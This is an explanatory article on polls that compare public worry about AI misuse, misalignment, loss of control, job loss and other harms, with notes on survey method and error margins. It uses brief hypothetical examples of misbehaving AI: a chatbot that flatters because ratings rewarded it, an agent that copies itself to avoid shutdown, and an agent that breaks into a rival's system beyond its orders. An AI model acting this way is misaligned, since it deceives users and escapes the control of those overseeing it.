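# How the public ranks AI misuse against misalignment, job loss and other AI concerns

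## The concerns and the questions that compare them

For about a decade, pollsters have asked people what worries them about artificial intelligence (AI). Many of their questions compare concerns such as criminal use of AI, job loss, faked news and systems that nobody can switch off. The central comparison is between misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI, through fraud, propaganda, repression or attacks. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Campaigners, companies and governments have reason to care which the public fears more, because misuse calls for policing and limits on who may use which AI systems, while misalignment calls for changes in how developers build and test them.

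### The concerns

Someone who uses AI to copy a young man's voice and ask his grandmother for bail money is misusing it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts worked on, calls scams like this "malicious use" and puts manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons in the same category. These harms range from a nuisance call to a pandemic, and a poll question usually names only some of them.

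An AI system can be misaligned without anyone intending harm. A chatbot might praise a hopeless business plan because praise earned higher ratings than candour during its training. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was right but no better at getting answers right. The ratings were a poor measure of what the developers wanted. A system can also learn the wrong thing from good feedback. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

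Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Polls often call such a system "rogue AI". In a small-scale case, a program that runs a company's computers might be ordered to shut down, only for staff to find that it has copied itself to machines elsewhere. Experts disagree sharply about how likely more serious cases are. Some consider them implausible, while others think they could end in human extinction.

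Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but a system can be misaligned and still be under human control. The flattering chatbot is misaligned, for example, but its user can close the window. Loss of control can also happen without misalignment because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, somebody could deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control. That would be both misuse and loss of control, so a survey respondent who fears it has no obvious option to choose.

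Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, such as one caused by nuclear war. The term describes the scale of a disaster, whatever its cause. AI could cause such a disaster through misuse, for example if terrorists used it to design a plague, or through loss of control, if a system escaped its makers and could not be stopped. A poll item such as "AI causes the end of the human race" therefore can't be classified as a concern about misuse or loss of control unless the rest of the question specifies the cause.

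Job loss is neither misuse nor misalignment. If a firm buys translation software and lets four of its five translators go, nobody has misused the software, and it has worked as its makers intended. Bengio and colleagues class labour market disruption as a "systemic" risk, meaning one that comes from wide use of the technology, and report that economists disagree about its size. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also separates changes in employment and education from catastrophic and existential risks, and describes these changes as harms that accumulate slowly.

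Many lists also include wider social harms. Bias is unfair treatment of some groups, as when a recruitment program marks down applications from women. Privacy is a person's right to control others' access to data about them, and a shop camera that recognises customers without asking them infringes it. (If a government uses the same camera to find its critics, that is repression, which counts as misuse.) Dependence on AI means losing skills or judgement by relying on it, as when a doctor stops checking the software's reading of a scan. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Pollsters also have to leave some dangers off their lists, and what they leave out affects the answers.

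### Four ways of asking

The simplest way to compare two dangers is a head-to-head question, which asks respondents to choose the one that concerns them more. The result clearly shows which danger ranks higher, or that the two are tied. But unless the pollster offers "neither" or "both equally" as an answer, the question forces people who care about neither danger to choose one. It also leaves out everything else that might worry them.

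A pick-list question asks respondents to choose one or a few items from a list of answers, called the option list. The results rank the concerns but don't measure how strongly people feel about them. Someone who is slightly uneasy about fraud and indifferent to the rest counts as much as someone who is very worried about fraud. If the question allows only one choice, a danger that everyone ranks second can also finish last.

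With a rating question, respondents say how worried they are about each item separately, usually on a scale from "very" to "not at all". The answers show how strong each worry is, but items can tie because a respondent can choose "very worried" for all of them. The order may also depend on which answers the analyst counts. One danger can rank first by the share who are "very worried" and another by the share who are "very" or "somewhat" worried, and both rankings are correct.

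An open question lets respondents answer in their own words, which shows what comes to mind unprompted. Someone then sorts the answers into categories, which takes judgement because "robots taking over" might mean jobs or control. Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* reports that many people skip such questions and that the answers vary a good deal in quality. Still, *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999), a review of the evidence on questionnaires, cites several studies in which open questions were more reliable and more valid than questions with fixed answers. It also reports that people given a list tend to choose from it even when their best answer is missing.

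Questions in any of these formats do not measure salience if they cover only AI. Salience is how important people find an issue compared with the other issues facing them or their country.

Percentages from different question formats can't be compared directly. An invented town of 100 people illustrates the problem. Forty of them rank fraud as their biggest fear, then job loss, then rogue AI. Thirty-five rank job loss first, then fraud, then rogue AI. The other 25 rank rogue AI first, then fraud, then job loss. When asked to rate each item, all 100 say they are worried about fraud and job loss, and all but the 35 who rank job loss first say they are worried about rogue AI.

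| Concern | Pick one | Pick two | Head-to-head with rogue AI | Rated "worried" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 40% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Job loss | 35% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Rogue AI | 25% | 25% | 25% | 65% |

The town's residents hold the same opinions in every column, yet one newspaper could report that a quarter of them fear rogue AI and another that two thirds do. Fraud ranks above job loss in the first two columns and ties with it in the last. The percentages come from different questions, so it would be a mistake to compare 25% with 65% as if worry had risen. With some care, readers can compare the order of the items across formats.

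The same thing happens in real polls. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 58% chose the economy when it was one of five options, but 35% named it when they had to answer in their own words. The share giving an answer outside those five was 43% in the open version and 8% in the closed one. Such contrasts are most convincing in a split-sample experiment, where the pollster gives random groups different wordings or lists, because any difference beyond chance must then come from the question.

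### Samples, weights and margins of error

A poll can represent a country only if its respondents resemble the population. The best way to achieve this is a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined how 112 studies had found their respondents. Only 18% used probability samples. Another 39% recruited people online and made some effort to match the population, and 43% recruited online with no such effort.

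Most online polls draw on a panel, a standing pool of people who answer surveys. Some pollsters, including Pew Research Center, recruit members offline, so people cannot simply volunteer. Others run opt-in panels, which anyone may join. Opt-in panels have a weakness for questions about AI, because people who sign up for web surveys probably use AI tools more than people who avoid the internet, and so may have different worries.

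Weighting partly corrects an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that people under 30 make up 20% of a country but only 10% of a poll's 1,000 respondents. The pollster counts each of the 100 young people as two and each of the other 900 as 0.89, so the total stays at 1,000 and young people make up 20% of it. But weighting can't correct for a difference the pollster hasn't measured. If the young people in the panel are keener on AI than young people in general, counting each of them twice doubles the distortion they cause.

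Weighting also reduces precision, because the result now depends more heavily on fewer people. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. By the method in Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, the design effect in the invented poll is 1.11, so its 1,000 interviews are about as precise as 900 unweighted ones. With a design effect of 1.5, they would be only as precise as 667.

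*How precise are polls really?* (Kennedy and Atske, 2026) describes the margin of error as a poll's "wiggle room". A margin of 3 points at the usual 95% level means that if the pollster ran the same poll 100 times, about 95 of the results would land within 3 points of the true figure. Langer Research notes that the calculation strictly requires a probability sample. If an opt-in poll reports a margin anyway, it is best read as a minimum.

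Polls also have sources of error besides chance in the choice of respondents. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a study of 4,221 late-campaign polls that put the real historical margin of error at 6 to 7 points, about twice the figure pollsters typically report. Polls about rogue AI can't be checked against an election result in this way, so there is no comparable measure of how far they are from the true share of people who worry about it.

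A ranking depends on the gap between two percentages, and the gap has a margin of its own. Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, derive it in a few steps. Give every respondent a score: +1 for choosing misuse, −1 for choosing loss of control, 0 for anything else. The average score is the gap, p₁ − p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that chose each answer. Squaring turns every −1 into +1, so the average squared score is p₁ + p₂. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Divide it by the number of respondents, n, take the square root, and the result is the standard error of the gap:

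√[ (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n ]

Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin.

Suppose that in a poll of 1,000 people, 34% pick misuse as their main worry and 29% pick loss of control. The shares sum to 0.63, and the square of their 0.05 difference is 0.0025, so the standard error of the difference is √((0.63 − 0.0025) / 1,000), or about 0.025. The 95% margin of error is therefore 4.9 points, just under the 5-point lead. But this formula assumes a simple random sample without weights. If weighting has a design effect of 1.5, the effective sample size falls to 667, the margin grows to about 6 points, and the lead is no longer distinguishable from chance.

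Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* suggests doubling the printed margin to estimate the margin for the gap between two answers. That works for a head-to-head question, where two answers take nearly all the responses, but it is too strict for a long list. If two answers are at 12% and 9%, again with 1,000 respondents and no weighting, the margin for the gap is 2.8 points, slightly less than the 3.1 the pollster would print for the whole poll.

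When respondents may pick several items, the formula makes the margin too wide, because anyone who picks both misuse and loss of control adds zero to the gap between them. The exact version subtracts twice the share who chose both, which pollsters seldom publish. Rating questions raise the same problem. Small groups within a poll need even more caution. Pew Research Center calculates that a subgroup of 160 people has a margin of 8 points for one percentage and 16 points for the gap between two.

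### Who pays and who writes the question

Dreksler and colleagues found that academics, polling firms, consultancies, think tanks, civil society groups and governments all run surveys on AI. AI companies and advocacy groups pay for many of the polls that compare AI dangers, and both have a stake in how those dangers rank. A group that campaigns about rogue AI benefits if that fear looks common, while a company that sells AI might prefer the public to worry about criminals rather than its product.

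Their numbers may still be accurate, but a sponsor can choose which harms to list, what to call them, and whether to publish the results. Dreksler and colleagues note that some firms and political pollsters generally keep their findings private. A figure about AI worries is therefore incomplete without the sponsor's name and the exact wording of the question. It is also useful to know when a pollster does not disclose the sponsor.

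A question's wording can affect the answers even when the pollster isn't trying to influence them. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether it was more important for President Bush to focus on domestic policy or on foreign policy, and 34% said foreign policy. When the alternative to domestic policy was "the war on terrorism", 52% chose it. The shares of people who choose "misuse of AI" and "criminals using AI to empty your bank account" as a concern could easily differ by as much.

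## Harm by people using AI against harm by AI acting on its own

The most direct comparison of the two dangers comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. It found that 52% of US adults were more concerned about "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% about "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little or no supervision.) Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. Quinnipiac ran the survey with its own schools of computing and business, not with an AI company or campaign group.

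The 19-point gap is much too large to be chance. Quinnipiac's interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers, which gives a probability sample. An earlier survey in the series, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reached 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March and had a margin of error of 3.3 points, including the design effect. That is as precise as a simple random sample of about 882 people. At the same precision, the margin for the gap between 52% and 33% would be

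1.96 × √[ (0.52 + 0.33 − 0.19²) / 882 ] ≈ 0.06

or 6 points. A July survey of 963 registered voters by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) was less precise, with a margin of 4.1 points, and at that precision the margin for the gap would be 7.4. In fact, a simple random sample of only 87 people would be enough to distinguish a 19-point gap from chance.

Even if the 12% who gave no opinion had all chosen autonomous agents, that answer would have reached 45%, still seven points behind.

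It is less clear what the respondents had in mind. Both options mention harm "to humanity", which hardly describes a fraudster copying a young man's voice to deceive his grandmother. Respondents who read the phrase literally were comparing something like an engineered plague with something like a machine takeover. Others may have read it loosely and thought of scams.

Some people may also have chosen the human option because they hold people responsible for whatever AI does. If a company releases an agent it knows is unreliable and the agent wipes a hospital's records, one respondent might blame the agent and another the managers, who didn't intend the harm but could have prevented it. Neither of Quinnipiac's options mentions carelessness.

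Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said in the release that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The result doesn't quite support his claim. Many more people chose human misuse, but each of them may have been only slightly more worried about it.

Worry about AI in general varies by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported on a September poll in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, while the share across generations ranged only from 31% to 39%. These splits don't show whether the parties would answer the head-to-head question differently, because Democrats could be more worried than Republicans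 about every danger and still rank the dangers in the same order.

### Worry about AI itself

The headline of the September release reported that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. That seems hard to reconcile with the 33% who chose autonomous agents.

Part of the explanation is that many people must have given both answers. The 73% who were concerned about survival and the 52% who chose human use add up to 125%, so at least 25% of adults are in both groups. That is nearly half of those who chose human use, and the overlap could be much larger.

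The survival question, as the Quinnipiac University Poll reports it, does not specify a cause, so it covers misuse as well as loss of control. The 73% figure is the share who are concerned that AI could endanger the human species by any route. A hasty reader could take it as the share who fear rogue AI agents, because the release introduces it by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". The title of International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) also slightly overstates the result, since almost half of that group were only "somewhat concerned".

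The rest of the September poll covered AI's effects in general and what companies and the government should do about them. One result in the table, on safety and innovation, comes from the International Business Times report.

| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Future AI systems threatening human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| AI's effect on daily life | More harm than good 53%, more good than harm 34%, no opinion 13% |
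| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none 45% |
| Guardrails for AI systems | Very important 74%, somewhat 17%, not so important 3%, not at all 4% |
| Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Safety or staying at the forefront of innovation | Safety 81%, innovation 14% |
| What US companies should do about the pace of development | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47%, other answers 23% |

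Most people who see human use of AI as the greater concern also support independent safety standards for AI companies. At least 38% of adults hold both views, which is nearly three quarters of those who chose human use. A safety standard can require a developer to check both whether its model helps people make weapons and whether it obeys an order to stop, so support for standards is poor evidence of which danger people have in mind.

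The same goes for the pace of development. Slowing down would give developers more time to deal with either danger, and more people chose slowing down than stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Most Americans in the CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more had a second worry about the models, so some people must have had both. The majority worried about AI acting on its own is compatible with Quinnipiac's 33%, because CBS counted everyone who had this worry, while Quinnipiac counted only those who put it ahead of harm by people.

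### Cases between misuse and misalignment

Asking people to choose between harm by people using AI and harm by AI acting on its own works less well for some of the harms they worry about most, because those harms do not clearly belong to one category.

Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to find out what a rival charges, and the agent guesses a password and copies the rival's private price list. This is misalignment rather than misuse, because the owner didn't ask for or intend the break-in. The owner hasn't lost control as long as he can still switch the agent off.

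If he had told the agent to break in, the same intrusion would be misuse, and the agent would have done what its user wanted. If he had said "get me those prices, I don't care how", people could reasonably disagree about whether it was misuse or misalignment. The cases differ in what the owner wanted, but the rival's security staff may never learn that, since they might see the same guessed password and copied file each time.

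Quinnipiac's options overlap, because the first describes who uses the AI and the second describes how independently the AI works. A thief who uses an autonomous agent to empty bank accounts fits both, so the poll doesn't settle which kind of harm worries the public more.

Questions about hacking have the same difficulty. ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos polled 2,545 US adults from 9 to 13 October 2026, with a margin of error of 2 points. According to KFBK News Radio's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), 73% saw a high risk of AI leading to hacking into secure systems, and 65% feared significant job losses. "Leading to" covers both a criminal gang using an AI tool and an AI agent overstepping its instructions. The poll therefore doesn't show that the public ranks misuse above job loss, even though hacking ranked above job loss.

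Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each one, are even harder to classify because a single weapon could cause harm in several of these ways. An army that sends one to kill enemy soldiers is causing harm deliberately, which fits the definition of misuse, although people who support the war would probably reject the word. If the weapon mistakes a wedding party for a troop convoy and attacks it, nobody intended those deaths. The cause may be a malfunction, or it may be misalignment if the system learned the wrong idea of a target in training. If the commanders can't call the weapon back, they have lost control of it.

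In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 51% of adults opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Among Gen Z, adults born from 1997 onwards, 69% were opposed and 24% in favour. The oldest group, born between 1928 and 1945, supported it by 47% to 32%. Opponents may distrust the military, the AI or both. O'Neill said the result reflects "the doubts people have about AI and who develops and controls it", which also covers distrust of both the technology and the people behind it.

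State surveillance may involve no misalignment, because a camera system that recognises every face it is meant to recognise is doing what its operators want. People disagree about whether such surveillance is harmful. In the March poll, 45% supported the military using AI in surveillance for security purposes and 44% opposed it, with wide differences between generations.

| Generation | Born | Support | Oppose | No opinion |
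|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 1997–2008 | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| Millennials | 1981–1996 | 44% | 49% | 7% |
| Gen X | 1965–1980 | 49% | 37% | 14% |
| Baby Boomers | 1946–1964 | 53% | 36% | 10% |
| Silent Generation | 1928–1945 | 48% | 29% | 23% |

A young opponent of this surveillance might call it repression, and therefore misuse, while an older supporter might call it protection. In a head-to-head question, the opponent would probably choose harm by people using AI, and so would someone who fears criminals. The 52% in Quinnipiac's September poll may well include both, and they could want opposite things from the government. For example, giving the police more power to monitor how people use AI might reassure someone who fears criminals but alarm someone who fears the state.

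Concentration of power raises another problem because the people under suspicion include those who make the AI. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but people can distrust a company's leaders without fearing its power. A company can deliberately gain power in a way that isn't obviously harmful, by selling a product that people like. Using AI to spy on politicians and blackmail them is misuse. If the company hands so many decisions to its AI systems that its managers can no longer overrule them, that is loss of control, even though the company may look more powerful than ever from outside.

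Someone who worries about powerful companies has no obvious answer to the head-to-head question. Remedies also involve trade-offs. Allowing only a few approved companies to run the most capable systems would keep those systems away from many criminals but give the companies more power.

### Two meanings of misinformation

Misinformation can mean propaganda or a mistake. A political campaign that uses AI to fake a recording of its opponent is misusing it. When a chatbot gives a voter the wrong election date, the person using the AI is the victim. That error may come from misalignment, for example if training rewarded confident answers over correct ones, or the system may lack the right information.

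Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026), an item from a US survey company, shows why the difference matters. It reports that 86% of adults were at least somewhat concerned about "misinformation in AI output". Of all respondents, 33% were extremely concerned, 26% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, while 9% were not concerned at all and 5% were unfamiliar with the topic. Verasight dated the item 12 May 2026, but the answers come from its *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), for which it questioned 1,519 adults from 3 to 8 September 2025.

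The words "in AI output" suggest a chatbot that gets things wrong, but a respondent could have thought of propaganda, since a fake news article written by AI is also AI output. The 86% figure does not show how many people thought of each, so it should not count as worry about misuse.

What the poll appears to show depends on whether misinformation is classed as misuse or as error. If it is classed as misuse, then misuse ranks first, four points ahead of job loss. Otherwise the poll has no measure of misuse, because none of the other concerns in the Verasight item is about people deliberately causing harm with AI. Those concerns were job loss (82%), bias in AI training and output (81%), and people forming relationships with AI (67%). The four-point lead is also small. Its margin of error could be as high as 3.7 points, depending on how many people were worried about one item and not the other,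 since the same people rated both.

The Quinnipiac University Poll came closer to separating the two meanings in March. One question, mainly about whether AI gets things right, asked how often people could trust information generated by AI, and 76% said only some of the time or hardly ever. Another question was about people's use of AI in politics. In response, 38% wanted the federal government to ban AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements, 45% wanted it to require disclosure, and 11% wanted no regulation.

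Deliberate fakes often spread through people who mean no harm. In the same poll, 28% said they had shared a video that they later learned was AI-generated. Making such a video to deceive people is misuse of AI, but sharing it in good faith is not.

### What a choice of two hides

The Quinnipiac University Poll reported no "both equally" answer to its head-to-head question, so people who feared both alike had to pick one or give no opinion. The question also doesn't measure how afraid people are. For example, a woman who rates her fear of people using AI at 9 out of 10 and her fear of autonomous agents at 8 would choose human use, and so would a neighbour who rates them at 2 and 1. Yet the woman is far more afraid of autonomous agents than her neighbour is of either.

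A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, gives some idea of how much concern the 33% leaves out. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many wanted the government to prioritise protecting the country's workers. This isn't a direct measure of fear, because people can want the government to guard against something without worrying much about it. Still, many people who put harm by people using AI first in a head-to-head question must also care whether humans can control AI.

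Misuse and loss of control can also be two stages of the same disaster. Suppose a criminal removes the safeguards from an AI agent, gives it access to a bank account, and tells it to make money and avoid being shut down. For the first month it runs scams for him, and the people it cheats are victims of misuse. Then it copies itself to computers he doesn't know about and carries on after he tells it to stop, so neither he nor anyone else controls it any longer.

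The order can also be reversed. A misaligned system might pay people to do physical tasks for it, or trick them into helping. If one of them knowingly used the system's instructions to sabotage a power station, the police would first find a person who had used AI to commit a crime, and might not discover until much later that the system had come up with the plan. Someone who feared this could reasonably give either answer to Quinnipiac's question.

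## Misuse, job loss and loss of control in long lists of harms

Longer lists compare misuse and loss of control with job loss and other harms. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults about 13 problems that AI might create for governments and companies. Respondents rated four highest for both likelihood and importance: surveillance that invades privacy, fake and harmful content online, cyberattacks, and poor protection of personal data. Most of these are forms of misuse. Job loss was on the list but was not among the top four.

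More recent lists place job loss higher, and in the largest survey it comes first.

### Job loss in first place

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, paid for that survey (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms from AI, flagged each one that concerned them personally, and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who answered "somewhat worried" or higher as worried, which was every answer except the lowest.

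According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*, 64% of Americans worried about job loss, 56% about "cognitive dependency" (becoming unable to think for themselves because they rely on AI), and 52% about misinformation. Criminal use and surveillance came next, but neither worried a majority. AI "going rogue" came last, at 27%.

No more than half of respondents worried about criminal use of AI, so it trailed job loss by at least 14 points and led rogue AI by at most 23. Terrorism also ranked somewhere between the top three concerns and rogue AI.

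Job loss was 12 points ahead of misinformation, so whether misinformation counts as misuse makes no difference here, unlike in Verasight's poll. The lead is also too large to be explained by chance. The survey's margin of error is 0.6 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 27,000 people. Even if the people worried about job loss and those worried about misinformation overlapped as little as possible, the margin of error for the gap would be only 1.1 points.

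Anthropic concluded that Americans tend to be more concerned about misuse than misalignment, because respondents cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than rogue AI. The ranking supports this conclusion, but rogue AI ranked below all 19 other harms, not just those involving misuse. "Going rogue" also describes loss of control, which is only one possible result of misalignment.

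The harms also differ in scale. The Decoder describes the bottom item as a rogue AI destroying civilisation, while criminal use can be as minor as a scam text message. Someone who gets a scam text every week has good reason to say that criminal use worries them. A respondent could consider rogue AI much worse and still not flag it because it seems unlikely.

Job loss was the top concern in every state, from 71% in Iowa to 57% in Mississippi. Some state samples were small, with a margin of error as high as 9.1 points in Wyoming, so the result in any one state is weak evidence. But if Americans were equally worried about job loss and dependency, dependency would have ranked higher in many states by chance.

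Job loss was also the most common fear among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%). It worried 66% of households without children and 59% of households with children. The share who were worried was almost 10 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among people who had not studied beyond high school. Anthropic points out that highly educated people tend to do the work that overlaps most with what AI can do.

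The difference by AI use was larger. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who did not use AI at all. Worry about dependency was 46% among daily users at work, 16 points lower than among people who never used AI at work. More daily users still worried about job loss than about dependency.

About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives, and they were less worried than the general public about each of the 20 harms. This doesn't prove that using AI reassures people, because people who were already relaxed about AI were probably more willing to use it. The group was also younger and more male than the population, and nearly two thirds described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. Education can't explain the difference, because the heaviest users were more likely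 to have been to college, and people with more education were more worried about job loss.

People who worried about cognitive dependency, the second-ranked concern, tended to rely less on AI than those who did not. About a fifth of them said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not worry about dependency. Worry also varied by occupation. The Decoder reports that 61% of people in education and in arts and design worried about dependency, compared with 39% of construction workers.

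Anthropic evidently didn't suppress results that were awkward for it. Job loss topped the list, and Anthropic sells AI to businesses that might use it to replace staff. The survey also found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how the technology develops, the lowest share for any institution included. But Anthropic chose the 20 harms, and a sponsor that chose others might have found a different order.

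### Misuse in first place

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a much smaller survey by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making. In October 2025, the site recruited 403 people in the United States through its own online platform, Positly, and asked them to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The concerns appeared one at a time in random order, so that the same ones didn't always come last, when people were tired.

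The table lists the concerns from the highest average rating to the lowest. The right-hand column classifies them by the definitions that respondents read.

| Place | Concern | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | Misuse |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation of individuals | Misuse |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Misuse |
| 4 | Elimination of jobs | Job loss |
| 5 | Concentration of power | Misuse or wider social harm |
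| 6 | Armed autonomous drones ("slaughterbots") | Misuse or loss of control |
| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AI | Gradual loss of control |
| 8 | Ideological bias | Misuse or wider social harm |
| 9 | Plagiarism of human work | Wider social harm |
| 10 | Bias and discrimination | Wider social harm |
| 11 | Inequality | Wider social harm |
| 12 | Secret use of AI, as in school essays | Usually minor misuse |
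| 13 | Superintelligence | Loss of control or misuse |
| 14 | Low-quality AI content | Wider social harm |
| 15 | Relationships with AI | Wider social harm |
| 16 | Suffering of AI systems | Harm to AI |

The three top-ranked harms were all forms of misuse. Misinformation counts as misuse more clearly here than in Verasight's poll, because the definition mentioned deepfakes and "swarms of online bots pretending to be humans", which somebody has to set up. The item on scams was broader than its name suggests, since one of its examples was highly personalised marketing email, which is usually legal.

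Job loss's place below all three is less certain. Travis M. calculated a 95% confidence interval for each average, which is the average plus or minus its margin of error. The intervals for the top three concerns did not overlap with any from fifth place down, but the interval for job loss overlapped with at least one of the top three.

Overlapping intervals don't prove a tie, however. The same people rated every concern, and someone who gave one concern a high rating tended to give the others high ratings too. This makes the gap between two averages more precise than the separate intervals suggest. If each rating has standard deviation σ and two ratings have correlation r, the variance of the difference between them is 2σ²(1 − r). The average correlation in the study was 0.48. With a σ of 1.2, which is plausible for a scale from 0 to 4, the 95% margin for the gap would be

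1.96 × √[ 2 × 1.2² × (1 − 0.48) / 403 ] ≈ 0.12

points. Each average on its own would also have a margin of about 0.12, so two intervals would overlap until the averages were 0.23 apart. A gap of 0.15 would then be too large to put down to chance, even though the intervals overlapped.

The ranking is less certain in the middle of the table. Travis M. writes in *What's scaring people about AI?*, the shorter write-up, that the concerns below the leaders "all clustered closely together". Many neighbouring intervals overlapped, so armed drones in sixth place and ceding control in seventh might well swap places in another sample. The suffering of AI systems is an exception, since its interval was well below all the others.

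Loss of control appears in the list in two very different forms. The item on ceding control described people gradually letting AI make more of society's decisions. Its longer description gave the examples of advertising agencies that let software pick their adverts and video sites that choose what people watch next, and in both cases people can still switch the system off.

Superintelligence, in 13th place, is closer to what polls call rogue AI. The definition described an AI that far surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation, "potentially in ways harmful to humanity". But it also called this a "hypothetical scenario", which may have lowered the ratings. None of the other definitions used that phrase. The longer description also included a form of misuse, in which a person who controlled a superintelligence might be able to control the world.

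So the most prominent forms of misuse ranked above both forms of loss of control, but milder misuse did not. Passing off AI work as one's own came 12th, five places below ceding control. This is unsurprising, since a student's dishonest essay does much less harm than a police state.

The study included a split-sample experiment on whether detail makes people more worried. One group of 200 read only a short definition of each concern. The other 203 also read a longer description with examples, such as a scammer who clones a child's voice or an AI that resists being stopped because its goal is to make money. Average concern was 0.14 points higher in the second group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

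Travis M.'s conclusion that the extra information made no difference is too strong. The difference of 0.14 was not significant, so its margin of error must be at least 0.14. The true effect could be zero, but it could also be 0.28 or slightly more, which would still be modest on a scale from 0 to 4. The result is also an average over all 16 concerns. If the longer text had raised worry about superintelligence and lowered worry about scams, the ranking could have changed while the average hardly moved.

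Every one of the 16 concerns was positively correlated with every other, so people who were more worried than average about scams tended to be more worried about superintelligence as well. Travis M. also ran a factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind a set of answers, and found that a single factor accounted for about half of the variation. The simplest explanation is that some people are more worried about AI in general, though it may instead be that some people choose high numbers on any scale. Either way, the ranking doesn't reflect a split between people who fear misuse and people who fear loss of control.

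Politics made little difference to these answers. More conservative respondents were slightly less concerned about inequality and about bias and discrimination, but not about any of the other 14 items. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned overall. Spiritual people were also more concerned about armed drones (a correlation of 0.25) and superintelligence (0.20). Together, the 12 personal characteristics Travis M. examined, including age, education, income and knowledge of AI, explained only 8% of the variation in average concern.

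The sample is the survey's main weakness. All 403 people had signed up to do studies online, and 300 of them said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI. Only one said they had none. A national population would include far more people who know little about AI, and they could rank the harms differently.

### A shorter list with a better sample

Misuse also came first in a poll that Ipsos ran for Reuters from 13 to 18 August 2025. Ipsos (2025) asked 4,446 US adults from a probability-based panel how concerned they were about four possible effects of AI, a much shorter list than Anthropic's or Clearer Thinking's. The margin of error was 1.5 points.

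| Concern | Very concerned | Very or somewhat | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI "being used to cause political chaos by our rivals" | 41% | 77% | 85% | 78% | 76% |
| AI "putting too many people out of work permanently" | 30% | 71% | 78% | 70% | 67% |
| AI companions replacing in-person relationships | 33% | 66% | 68% | 69% | 64% |
| The electricity that AI requires | 28% | 61% | 69% | 55% | 61% |

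The party columns show the share of people who were very or somewhat concerned. Political chaos came first and job loss second in all three groups, although among Republicans job loss was only one point ahead of AI companions. The parties differed most over electricity, which concerned 69% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans.

Political chaos led job loss by six points overall. The margin of error for that gap is at most 2.2 points, so the lead is unlikely to be chance. The lead was larger when counting only people who were very concerned. Job loss ranked less consistently, coming second by the broader count but third, behind AI companions, among the very concerned. If every answer except "not at all concerned" counts as concern, political chaos and job loss tie at 91%.

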